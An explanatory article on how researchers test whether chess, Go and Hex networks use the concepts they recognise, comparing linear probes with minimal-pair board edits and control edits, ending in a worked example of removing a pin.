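# Minimal-pair tests of whether a neural network uses the concepts it recognises

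## Board-game networks and the difference between recognising a concept and using it

A minimal-pair test checks whether a neural network uses a concept that it can recognise. The experimenter takes a board-game position and makes a second version without the arrangement of pieces that makes the concept true, changing as little else as possible. The network then runs on both boards. If the concept matters to the network's play, its move preferences or its estimate of the result should shift in the direction that the concept predicts. Researchers need such tests because a concept can be readable from a network's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving the board and producing an answer, without influencing the answer.

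Many of the networks in this literature descend from AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained it on chess, shogi and Go by having it play against itself, with no knowledge beyond the rules. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero for chess. The Maia networks are instead built to predict the move that a human player of a given rating would make.

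### From the board to the two outputs

These networks have a shared encoder, which turns a board into activations, and two output heads that use those activations. The policy head scores the moves, and the value head estimates the result. In a description of a minimal-pair test, "the model's own heads" means these two output heads, not attention heads. Attention heads are components inside the layers of a transformer, the type of network behind language models and the newer chess networks, and they move information from one square to another.

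A board enters the network as a stack of grids of zeros and ones. One grid marks the squares with white knights, another the squares with black pawns, and so on. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that came before AlphaZero, took in 19 × 19 × 17 such numbers, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). An AlphaZero-style chess network takes in the current board and the seven before it, as *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) describes. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues replaced the grids with 64 tokens, one per square, for the transformer they built into Leela and the latest Maia. Each token holds twelve numbers per board, one for every combination of piece type and colour, so eight boards give 96 numbers per square. The Maia version adds another 256 that encode the two players' ratings.

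Deleting a knight from only the current board leaves it on the seven earlier boards in the input, as if the knight had vanished between moves. Monroe and colleagues fill a missing history by repeating the earliest available board. Repeating an edited board in the same way gives it a consistent history, though one that no real game has.

In the convolutional networks the encoder is a chain of residual blocks. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) gives the step for AlphaZero's chess network:

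$$z_l = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_{l-1} + g_l(z_{l-1}))$$

Here $z_l$ is the activation after block $l$, $g_l$ is a pair of convolutions (each combines a square's numbers with those of its neighbours), and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The network has 19 such blocks. Each block adds to what it receives, so what block 5 computes can remain after block 19 whether or not any later layer uses it. In the transformers, attention heads do much of the mixing between squares. Monroe and colleagues show a board on which the attention from White's rook on c1 points to a pinned black knight on c5.

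After the encoder, the network splits into a policy head and a value head. In AlphaZero's chess network, the policy head adds two layers and the value head adds three. The policy head produces a logit for each move, which is a raw score before it is converted into a probability. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) describes the standard value head, which outputs a single number between −1 and 1. Monroe and colleagues' value head instead outputs three logits, for win, draw and loss. Their policy head fills a 64 × 64 table with a score for each pair of starting and destination squares, so a knight move from b5 to c7 has its own entry, which an experimenter can compare between the two boards.

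Silver and colleagues trained the encoder and both output heads together, on the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the value head's estimate, $z$ is the result of the self-play game (−1, 0 or +1), $\mathbf{p}$ is the policy head's distribution over moves and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the distribution that a tree search reached from the same position. The last term penalises large weights. Nothing in the loss mentions forks or any other human concept. Training strengthens the trace of a concept if that helps to predict results or to predict the search's moves, and a concept that helps with one of these may do nothing for the other. So a test has to report the two output heads separately.

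In play, AlphaZero also searches through many possible continuations, guided by the network. The tests that matter here leave out the search and read the output heads directly, because a search can find a fork by trying moves even when nothing in the network represents one. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) found that, during training, an AlphaZero agent for Hex began to pass tests of game concepts with search before its policy head passed them alone. The output heads are still strong enough on their own to be worth testing. The policy head of Monroe and colleagues' Leela network solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles without search.

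### Fork, pin, ladder and bridge

In chess, a fork is an attack by one piece on two or more enemy pieces at once, and the opponent can usually save only one. A pin is an attack on a piece that cannot move away without exposing a more valuable piece behind it on the same line. In Go, a ladder is a sequence in which one player keeps reducing a group of stones to one liberty (an empty point next to the group) and the other keeps extending the group diagonally across the board, until it reaches the edge and is captured or connects to a friendly stone and escapes.

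In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a hexagonal grid, and whoever joins their own two sides of the board with an unbroken chain wins. There are no captures or draws. A bridge is two stones of one colour with two empty cells between them, each touching both stones. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other, so the stones are effectively connected.

Whether a bridge exists depends on only four cells, whereas a stone on the far side of a Go board can determine if a ladder works. It is therefore harder for an experimenter to remove a ladder without changing anything else than to do the same with a bridge.

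### Three causal claims

Suppose a chess network's preference for a knight move drops once the fork has gone from the board. The influence could have travelled by either of these routes:

> fork on the board → the network's representation of the fork → output
>
> fork on the board → other activations → output

Three claims are easy to run together here:

- The structure affects the output. Some route carries the influence, no matter which.
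- The representation affects the output. Change the representation and the output changes, whatever set the representation in the first place.
- The structure affects the output through the representation. The upper route carries influence from end to end.

A toy network makes the difference exact. Let its evaluation be $y = ar + cq + bm$, where $r$ is the activation that researchers have identified as the fork representation, $q$ is some other activation that also responds to forks (a count of attacked pieces, say), and $m$ is the material balance. Deleting the forking knight changes the evaluation by

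$$\Delta y = a\,\Delta r + c\,\Delta q + b\,\Delta m$$

and the two outputs reveal only this sum. The structure affects the output if $a\,\Delta r + c\,\Delta q$ is not zero. The representation affects the output if $a$ is not zero. For the structure to affect the output through the representation, the product $a\,\Delta r$ has to differ from zero, which takes both a representation that responds to the fork and an output that responds to the representation.

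If $a = 0$, a researcher could read $r$ perfectly and see the evaluation fall when the knight is removed, even though $r$ has no effect on the evaluation. Conversely, if $a$ is large but $r$ tracks something other than forks, changing $r$ directly will change the evaluation even though forks never affect it through $r$. The terms can also cancel, so an unchanged evaluation does not prove that the network ignores $r$. The term $b\,\Delta m$ is the effect of having one knight fewer, which is unrelated to forks. Control edits, which are of the same kind and size but don't change whether the concept is present, are used to estimate this term.

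"Recognition is causal" is a claim about the product of $\Delta r$ and $a$. "Recognition" refers to $\Delta r$, meaning that researchers can read the concept from the activations on new boards better than suitable baselines allow, and "causal" refers to $a$. The claim is true only if the output heads read the same state that the structure sets, in which case the network makes causal use of the concept. Two boards and their outputs cannot establish this on their own. Activation patching, which inserts activations recorded on one board into a run on the other, directly tests the internal state in the middle of the diagram.

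In practice as well as in toy examples, a network can use a concept without relying entirely on the representation of it that researchers find. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) tested five image networks on 18 invented classes, each a combination of a layout, a shape and a stroke. They rendered matched images that kept the sizes and positions of the shapes and changed only one of these properties. The networks labelled about 98% of the images correctly, so the visible structure affected the output. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a concept from activations, could also identify the individual properties. Lovering and Pavlick then erased a property from the activations until probes for it performed at roughly chance, but the networks still told classes apart by that property far more often than chance.

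Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the prediction relied on a different part of the activations from the part the probe read. They are rightly cautious about this interpretation, because the erasure removed a single linear direction and further rounds damaged every property at once, so the erasure method may be at fault. Another reason for caution is that the final classifier was also a linear layer, which they had trained on top of the encoder. A game-playing network's policy and value heads are already part of the network and produce its actual outputs, so it allows a cleaner test of the same question.

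### From linguistics to the board

Linguists pair words such as "pat" and "bat", which differ in one sound, to show that a language uses that difference to distinguish meanings. They also pair sentences, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here", which differ only in number agreement. Researchers in language processing adopted this method to catch systems that gave right answers for wrong reasons. To make a contrast set, they alter existing test examples slightly, usually so that the correct label changes, and check whether the system's answer changes with it. Counterfactual data, such as a film review rewritten just enough to turn praise into complaint, has the same form and can also be used for training.

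The philosopher Jacqueline Harding gives an invented example in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). A language model reads "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and names the patient as the one who is unwell. If "he" replaces "she", the model names the doctor. The pair by itself supports only the claim that the pronoun affects the answer, which is weaker than the natural hypothesis that the model represents the doctor as male.

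Lovering and Pavlick also worked on the Hex study, which applied probes and behavioural tests from language processing to AlphaZero. The behavioural tests place a template such as the bridge on the board, connect it to the edges, and arrange the opponent's stones so that one wrong reply loses the game. If White enters the bridge, Black has to fill the other cell. By the end of training, the agent could win with all of the concepts that favour their owner. But the tests included no matching boards without the bridge, and Lovering and colleagues concede that every test of this kind could also count as a test of blocking a chain that is about to win. They also state that they ran no counterfactual study. A minimal pair would add a board with the same number of stones and a broken bridge.

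Such pairs are easier to build in games than in language because the rules of a game are exact. A program can decide whether a bridge is present and which moves are legal, whereas only human judgement can settle whether a rewritten sentence has changed in sentiment and nothing else. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed AlphaZero for many human chess concepts and stated that their method measured correlation, not causation. The best route they knew to causal claims requires a generative model that can produce inputs with the concept set to a chosen value. This is hard to do for photographs, but on a board an experimenter can often set the concept by moving a piece.

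Games also offer a reference engine, a strong search program or exact solver that shows how an edit changed the position. Removing a knight to eliminate a fork also changes the rest of the position, and a network's evaluation should fall if the position has become worse. Hex on small boards has perfect-play baselines, so the change can be measured exactly. In chess, experimenters rely in practice on an engine such as Stockfish, whose score for a complicated position is only a very good estimate, although McGrath and colleagues describe the truth about chess positions as "ultimately verifiable".

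An edited chess position may never arise in a real game, so the network has had no training on anything like it. In Hex, the players alternate turns, so adding or removing one stone can leave a number of stones that the rules do not allow. Lovering and colleagues add stray stones to their test boards to make them valid.

### What counts as a representation

The middle term of the diagram, "representation", still needs a definition. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word. An internal state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that later stages can process, and the system may actually use it. In much of machine learning, carrying information is enough, so any non-constant function of the input counts as a representation. By that standard,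 a chess network represents every fork at its input layer, because the position of the pieces already determines whether a fork exists. It is more informative to learn that the encoder has put the fork into a form that a simple classifier can read. Even that does not show that the network uses the information, because Baker and colleagues allow for a state that holds goal-relevant information in an easily decodable format but plays no part in behaviour.

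Harding proposes three criteria as building blocks, not as a strict definition. She splits the system in two at a chosen layer. In a board-game network, the downstream part would be the encoder blocks after that layer and the output heads.

Her Information criterion requires the activations $h$ to reduce uncertainty about the property $Z$ by enough, as measured by the mutual information $I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$. A probe that predicts the property well on fresh inputs is evidence of this, because its expected loss cannot be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known.

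To use the property, the system must draw on that information in performing its task. Harding tests this by altering the activation so that the downstream part can no longer extract the property, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse. Removing the property and preserving the rest are both hard. Nobody knows how the later layers decode the property, so she requires the information to drop for every plausible probe. The same activations also carry other properties, so probes for those must give nearly the same predictions as before. For a fork, this would mean erasing "fork" while keeping "a knight stands on c7", "the king is in check" and "the rook is under attack". A fork is little more than a combination of such facts, and a network may not represent the combination separately from them.

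On Harding's definition, an activation misrepresents a property if correcting it would improve the output. Lovering and colleagues mention that AlphaZero seemed unable to follow the implications of a ladder to the end. Imagine a Go network whose internal state registers a ladder as working when a distant stone breaks it, and whose policy head favours the losing chase. If setting that state to "broken" led the policy head to a better move, the original state was a misrepresentation. If the network had no ladder state to correct, the same bad move would show only that the network lacked a representation of the ladder's status.

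Information alone cannot supply this criterion, as an example from Baker and colleagues shows. A person who puts on glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side, even though her visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's. The error appears only when one considers how the rest of the system uses those states.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts Harding's criteria of information and use but rejects two other parts of the account. It argues that misrepresentation explains nothing on its own and so should not be a criterion, and that tying representation to a particular task makes explanations less general. The second objection seems weaker for a network with two output heads, because a fork representation might affect the policy head but not the value head, and saying only that the network represents forks would hide this. The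 first objection may be right as a matter of definition, but the misrepresentation criterion is still useful in experiments because it predicts that a network that uses a fork representation will choose worse moves on boards where that representation is wrong.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses what such a state represents, using the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. If a state responds to real forks and also to some positions that merely resemble forks, it might represent forks and sometimes err, or it might represent "fork or lookalike" and never err. Correlations between boards and activations do not show which reading is right. The paper also considers the parts of the system that use the state, which in a board-game network are the later layers and the output heads. If the policy head also raises the logit of the "forking" move on the lookalike boards,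 where the move loses a knight for nothing, that is a reason to treat the state as a fork representation that has misfired.

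## The case for reading concepts from a network's activations

A probe needs only labelled positions, whereas a researcher has to design each minimal pair and then check what else the edit changed. Once a researcher has run the network over a large set of boards and saved the activations, testing for another concept takes one more small regression, at any layer and any stage of training. McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for 116 concepts of their own, including forks and pins, and for the components of Stockfish 8's evaluation function. They probed after each of the network's 20 layers (an initial convolution and 19 residual blocks) and at many points during training.

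Probes can also find information that no single move reveals. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million human games. A linear probe on the larger model's activations could tell whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on a copy of the model with random weights. Weak and strong players often choose the same move, so the model's preferred move in one position would not have shown that it had information about the player's rating. McGrath and colleagues could also read from AlphaZero's activations whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, although the policy head does not score the opponent's moves.

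A probe can look for concepts that are too vague to edit out of a position. One example is the Go term *sente* (roughly, having the tempo). It is hard to see how anyone would build a minimal pair for it, as there is no rule for which stone to remove. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) collected 10,000 Go games with human comments and trained probes on two Go networks to predict whether the comment on a position would use terms such as *sente*. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random position whose comment uses the term above a random one whose comment doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing. The Go terms averaged about 0.7, significantly better than the ordinary words used as controls. However, one control word, "opponents", scored 0.85 on one network and 0.89 on the other, probably because it tends to accompany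 Go terms.

### Training and scoring a linear probe

The procedure has five steps, shown here with the choices that McGrath and colleagues made:

1. Define the concept as a function $c$ that gives each position a number. For a fork this is 1 or 0, and for the mobility of the pieces it is a score.
2. Label a large set of positions. They took theirs from 100,000 human games and removed duplicates. For yes-or-no concepts they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples.
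3. Run the network on every position, without changing its weights, and record the activations $z$ at one layer. Each AlphaZero layer has 16,384 of them.
4. Fit one weight per activation so that the weighted sum predicts the label.
5. Score the predictions on positions that played no part in the fitting.

For a yes-or-no concept, step 4 means finding the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

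$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(\sigma(w^\top z_n + b) - c_n\bigr)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 + \lambda|b|$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The $\lambda$ terms penalise large weights and push most of them to zero, so the probe can use only a few activations. This is partly to prevent overfitting and partly to keep the probe weak, because a powerful probe could work out the concept for itself from the positions of the pieces.

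McGrath and colleagues scored yes-or-no concepts as $2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$, which makes guessing 0 and perfection 1. For numerical concepts they used

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $\hat{c}_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the average value of the concept. A probe that always predicts the average scores 0.

A linear probe measures how well a linear function can extract a concept from a layer's activations, so a low score doesn't show that the concept is absent. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example in which a network stores two rarely active features in a single number. The best linear decoder recovers half the variance of each feature, while a decoder with one simple nonlinearity recovers nearly all. The sparsity penalty can also cause a probe to miss a concept.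 McGrath and colleagues imagine a network that represents a capturable queen at the square where it stands. A sparse probe might keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often capturable, and so miss capturable queens elsewhere.

### Baselines

A high score means little until one knows what a probe would have scored anyway. Three baselines are simple to run:

- A probe on the raw board takes the network's input in place of its activations. If it does equally well, the network's computation has not made the concept any more readable. Piece counts are like this in AlphaZero.
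- A probe on an untrained network uses the same architecture with random weights. Random layers still mix the inputs in many new ways, which gives the probe more to work with, so this baseline is often harder to beat than the raw board.
- A probe with shuffled labels sees the real activations but random answers. On new positions it can do no better than the frequencies of the labels allow. If only 10% of positions contain a fork, it can reach 90% accuracy by always answering no.

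Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, ran the second of these on a chess language model. A probe for whether the player to move may still castle scored 0.89 on a model with random weights. It scored 1.00 on the trained model, only 0.11 higher, so a high probe score may owe little to training.

| Concept | Trained model | Random weights |
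|---|---|---|
| Player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Squares under threat | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Piece on each square | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the high scores on random weights to correlations with the move number and with patterns in the text, such as the special notation for castling. Players tend to castle early, so a probe that recovers roughly how long the game has lasted can often guess correctly. Castling rights would be an even less informative concept to test in AlphaZero, because they are part of the network's input.

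The scores in the table are F1 scores, not accuracies. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). It depends heavily on how common the concept is. A probe that always predicts yes scores 0.89 on a concept that holds in 80% of positions, and one that always predicts no scores 0. The near-zero scores for forks and pins may partly reflect their rarity, so they don't prove that random weights preserve nothing about forks. Even so, the rise from 0.01 to 0.68 is much better evidence of learning than a perfect score for castling.

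### Control tasks and selectivity

Shuffling the labels position by position destroys every pattern, so it can't expose a probe that succeeds by memorising some recurring clue. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a baseline for this. They worked with language, where the real task might be to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets one random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses "walk" as an illustration: a probe could learn that this word goes with "verb" without using anything about its role in the sentence. The control task measures how well the probe can do that sort of memorising. The score is then

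$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that gets 95% on the real task and 60% on the control task has a selectivity of 35 points. If it gets 92% on the control task, its 95% is hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that low selectivity makes it unclear what the probe has exploited. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy at identifying word classes, which is one argument for keeping probes linear.

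Researchers disagree about how far to trust selectivity. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, which makes it a poor match for a real linguistic task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. That gap made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Selectivity assumes that only the probe can learn random labels, but activations carry the identity of each word, which determines the label in a control task. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, use a different score that takes the probe's complexity into account: the number of bits needed to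 transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations.

Chess has no direct counterpart to a recurring word, so a more useful example is *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), where probes predict whether patching in a particular hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state came. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among states from the same place in the reasoning. The real probes still did better, by 0.26 to 0.28 in AUC on average. The same idea would work for castling if a researcher shuffled the labels only among positions with the same move number. The control probe would then benefit as much as the real probe from reading the move number, and the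 real probe would have to score higher than the control.

### AlphaZero, 2021

When McGrath and colleagues began, it was unclear whether a network that had never seen a human game would develop anything like human chess concepts. They used the raw-board baseline and a random numerical target as controls, and plotted each concept's score by layer and training step. Many scores started to rise around step 32,000 of a million, when the network's opening play was also changing rapidly. Stockfish 8's overall evaluation of a position could barely be read from the activations early in training, but from step 64,000 a probe after ten layers explained more than 75% of its variance. A second training run gave very similar results.

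The depth at which a score rises is also informative. Convolutions are local, so information about a bishop takes several layers to cross the board, and scores for check and for capturing the queen rise over the early layers. The score for a mate threat rises throughout the network. But some scores, including the one for the difference in piece counts, peak early and then fall sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers either use the information and discard it, or store it in a nonlinear form that the probe cannot read.

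In 12 of the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off, the prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can leave out a pending capture because its search will resolve it. AlphaZero's network seems to account for the capture, and the probe's predictions reflected this.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the value head's output from the concepts. Material was the main predictor early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later. They computed the concepts from the board, not from the activations, so the result shows that the concepts correlate with the output but not that the network uses its own representations of them.

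### A chess transformer and Chess960, 2025

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search. The model is much weaker at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-rank pieces, making memorised openings useless. The researchers chose six strategic concepts, such as knight outposts and control of the centre, from a standard test suite, and had experts label 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept.

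On standard chess, the probes reached up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50 to 65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 10 to 20% when they trained probes on standard positions and tested them on Chess960. But their table shows smaller losses of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, averaging 7.6 over the 18 combinations of concept and probe. Even as a proportion of the original accuracy, the largest loss is 15%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, and that its deeper layers move away from human concepts towards "alien" ones.

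The scores are too weak to support either conclusion. Lomasov and colleagues report no probe on the raw board or on an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of the 85% the network had to learn. The early layers are also the closest to the input. The probes may score lower on Chess960 because they rely on features that accompany knight outposts only in standard chess. Training and testing probes on Chess960 alone should show whether the drop comes from the probes or the network. Those probes generally did no better, but 240 positions are very few for fitting weights to 1,024 activations.

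McGrath and colleagues' two explanations also apply to the fall in accuracy in deeper layers, and there is direct evidence that a linear probe can miss information that is still present. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and reconstruct it almost perfectly. During training, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at telling whether White had a queen, even though the reconstruction still contained that information. A small neural network used as a probe tracked it properly. Lomasov and colleagues also tried a nonlinear probe, and its accuracy fell with depth too. However, it was the least accurate of their three probes almost everywhere, so its decline is weak evidence that the concepts had gone.

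### Information that is present but unused

A concept can pass every baseline and still have no effect on play, as in the toy network with $a = 0$. Forks, for instance, might become readable only because the network counts attacked pieces for some other purpose. McGrath and colleagues concede that a probe cannot distinguish a concept from something that reliably accompanies it. Shi and colleagues grade evidence about features on a six-level scale and put a successful probe near the bottom. The upper levels require intervening on the feature and measuring a change in behaviour.

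How much this matters in practice depends on whether the concepts that are easy to read tend to be the important ones. Pálsson and Björnsson tested this on the evaluation network of Stockfish 15.1. They trained one regular network and six restricted ones, removing every position that contained a particular concept from each restricted network's training data. They then had each restricted engine play 9,000 games against the regular engine and measured the concept's importance by the restricted engine's loss in Elo, the standard rating scale. They also used a million positions to probe the regular network for each concept with a linear probe, decision trees and a small neural network.

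| Concept hidden in training | Elo lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a bishop pair | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a rook pair | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a knight pair | 10.0 |
| Each side's only bishop is on the opposite colour | 6.7 |
| Five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The correlation between probe accuracy and Elo loss was 0.69 for the linear probe, 0.68 for the decision trees and 0.73 for the neural network. In his thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson calls probe accuracy and Elo loss "only moderately correlated". The bishop pair and the knight pair had almost the same probe accuracy, yet hiding the bishop pair reduced Elo more than twice as much. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network did not improve the correlations, which were 0.64 to 0.72. Subtracting the accuracy on the restricted network raised them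 to 0.83 to 0.92.

These correlations rest on only six concepts, too few to establish that the relationship is moderate or that one probing method beats another. For a correlation of 0.7 across six points, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.96. The pair of concepts with equal readability and unequal importance is more convincing. The improved score is also not fully independent of the measure it predicts, because both compare the regular network with one trained without the concept. It also requires retraining the network for every concept, whereas probing was attractive because it took little computation.

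Elo loss is an imperfect measure of how much a network uses a concept. A network trained without examples of a bishop-pair advantage may learn to value bishops in another way, and the loss would then understate how much the regular network depends on the concept. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that discarding positions may also remove other useful information. The engines searched 14 to 16 plies (moves by either side) ahead, which could make up for some errors in evaluation.

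The probers' best reply is that a probe can be the start of a causal test. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the activations, and an experimenter can push the activations along it. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen picked a piece that the language model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square, without changing the text of the game. If the model uses this representation, its next moves should be legal on a board without the piece. For the larger model, 92% of moves were legal on that board, compared with 40.5% when he left the activations unchanged. This is strong evidence that the model uses the piece positions that the probe reads.

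The reply works less well for tactical concepts. Piece positions were an unusually easy target, since Karvonen's probes read them with 99.6% accuracy. For forks, the linear probe on his smaller model had an F1 score of only 0.68. Subtracting that probe's direction would remove something loosely related to forks, so a change in the model's moves would be hard to attribute to the fork. Karvonen's intervention also blurred the model's representation of other pawns, and McGrath and colleagues warn that changing activations directly may push a network into states that never occur in play.

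## The case for removing the structure and watching the network's own outputs

In structure removal, the experimenter changes the board and reads the network's policy and value outputs, without adding a probe. If these outputs change more when a pin is removed than when a similar edit keeps it, some part of the network depends on the pin or on something that disappeared with it. The experimenter doesn't need to know which activations are responsible.

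In *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, Spinnato (2025) notes that chess authors encourage players to use an informal version of this test, mentally removing pieces to find out what matters in a position. He applies the idea to engines by deleting pieces and recording the change in evaluation. But deleting a piece removes much more than a single concept, so testing one concept requires further steps.

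### The procedure

1. Write the concept as a rule that a program can apply to any board.
2. State in advance which output should change, and in which direction.
3. Edit the board so that the rule no longer holds, changing as little else as possible.
4. Check that the new board is legal, and use a reference engine to find out how the edit changed the value of the position and its best moves.
5. Run the network on both boards, and record the probe's reading, the policy head's logits and the value head's estimate.
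6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with control edits.
7. Calculate the change within each pair before averaging over pairs.

The first step, writing a rule that identifies the structure, is difficult. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models to explain why a chess engine preferred one move to another by writing true-or-false rules as short programs. A good rule had to be true on positions that followed the better move and false on positions that followed the worse one. They also tested each rule on near misses, which were positions from the same line of play where a later weak move had lost the advantage. In one example, the rule "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the first two groups perfectly but was also true on a near miss, so it had little to do with the advantage. Each rule's score was its lowest accuracy over the three groups. With direct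 prompting, the best of eight models averaged only 17.3%. A rule for pins can fail in the same way if it checks only that a rook, a knight and a king share a file, because it will also count positions where a pawn stands between them.

The second step matters because networks respond to almost any edit. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) moved a king or a pawn in 25 chess puzzles, and a language model's most probable move changed in every variant. The edits were not meant to preserve the puzzle's solution, so many of the changes may have been correct. But a change of move alone does not show that a model uses any particular concept.

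For the policy head, the prediction should be about one move's logit relative to the others, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. This also deals with a problem that Pálsson and Björnsson mention when discussing earlier work on deleting pieces. If deleting a queen affects every continuation equally, the queen doesn't explain why the network prefers one of them.

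The engine check catches side effects that a person might miss. In one of Spinnato's positions, White is losing and has a pawn on f4. Deleting a pawn should make White's position worse, but deleting this one helps White on average, because White then has a checkmate on several of the edited boards.

The effect of an edit has to be measured within each pair, because positions differ from one another far more than most edits change them. Suppose that removing a structure lowers White's win probability from 0.90 to 0.85 in one position and from 0.30 to 0.22 in another. The gap between 0.90 and 0.30 is much larger than either change, but the logits fall consistently within the pairs, by 0.46 and 0.42. Pairs from the same game are not independent, so the margin of error should be calculated over games.

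### Three ways to remove a pin

In an invented position with White to move, White has a king on g1, a rook on e1, a knight on b3 and pawns on a2, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on e8, a rook on a8, a knight on e5 and pawns on a7, d6, g7 and h7. The white rook pins the black knight to the king. White can win the knight by moving the pawn from f2 to f4, because the pawn then attacks the knight, which has no legal move. Without the pin, the knight could jump to d3 and attack both the rook and the pawn.

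Removing the pin should lower both the policy head's logit for f2–f4 relative to White's other moves and White's win probability. An experimenter can remove the pin by moving the king, blocking the line or removing the attacker.

| Edit that removes the pin | What else changes | Control edit that keeps the pin |
|---|---|---|
| Move Black's king from e8 to f8 | Black can no longer castle, and the king guards different squares | Move the king from e8 to e7 |
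| Block the file by moving Black's pawn from h7 to e7 | Black's kingside has one pawn fewer, and the d6 pawn gains a defender | Move the pawn from h7 to c7 |
| Delete White's rook | White is a rook down | None, as White has no other rook |
| Move White's rook from e1 to d1 | The rook can capture the undefended pawn on d6 | Move the rook from e1 to e2 |

The first two control edits are good matches because a king on e7 has also lost the right to castle and a pawn on c7 also defends d6. Deleting the rook has no good control in this position, and it changes the material balance enough to change the value head's output even if nothing in the network represented pins. Moving the rook to d1 preserves the material but gives White a free pawn, which the control edit does not reproduce.

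Running more than one of these edits is useful because each preserves different features of the position. The rook still attacks the knight after Black's king moves or the pawn blocks the file behind the knight, but not after the rook leaves the file. If the network's preference for f2–f4 falls only when the rook leaves, the network may be responding to the attack on the knight rather than to the pin.

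### Control edits and the size of the effect

For a value head that gives a win probability $p$, the effect of one edit is the change in the logit:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

The estimate for the concept is the change under removal minus the change under the control edit:

$$D = \Delta_{\text{removal}} - \Delta_{\text{control}}$$

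In an invented example, removing a pin lowers White's win probability from 0.70 to 0.45. A control edit of the same kind on a closely matched board lowers the probability from 0.68 to 0.60.

| Edit | Before | After | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.70 | 0.45 | −1.05 |
| Control | 0.68 | 0.60 | −0.35 |
| Difference | | | −0.70 |

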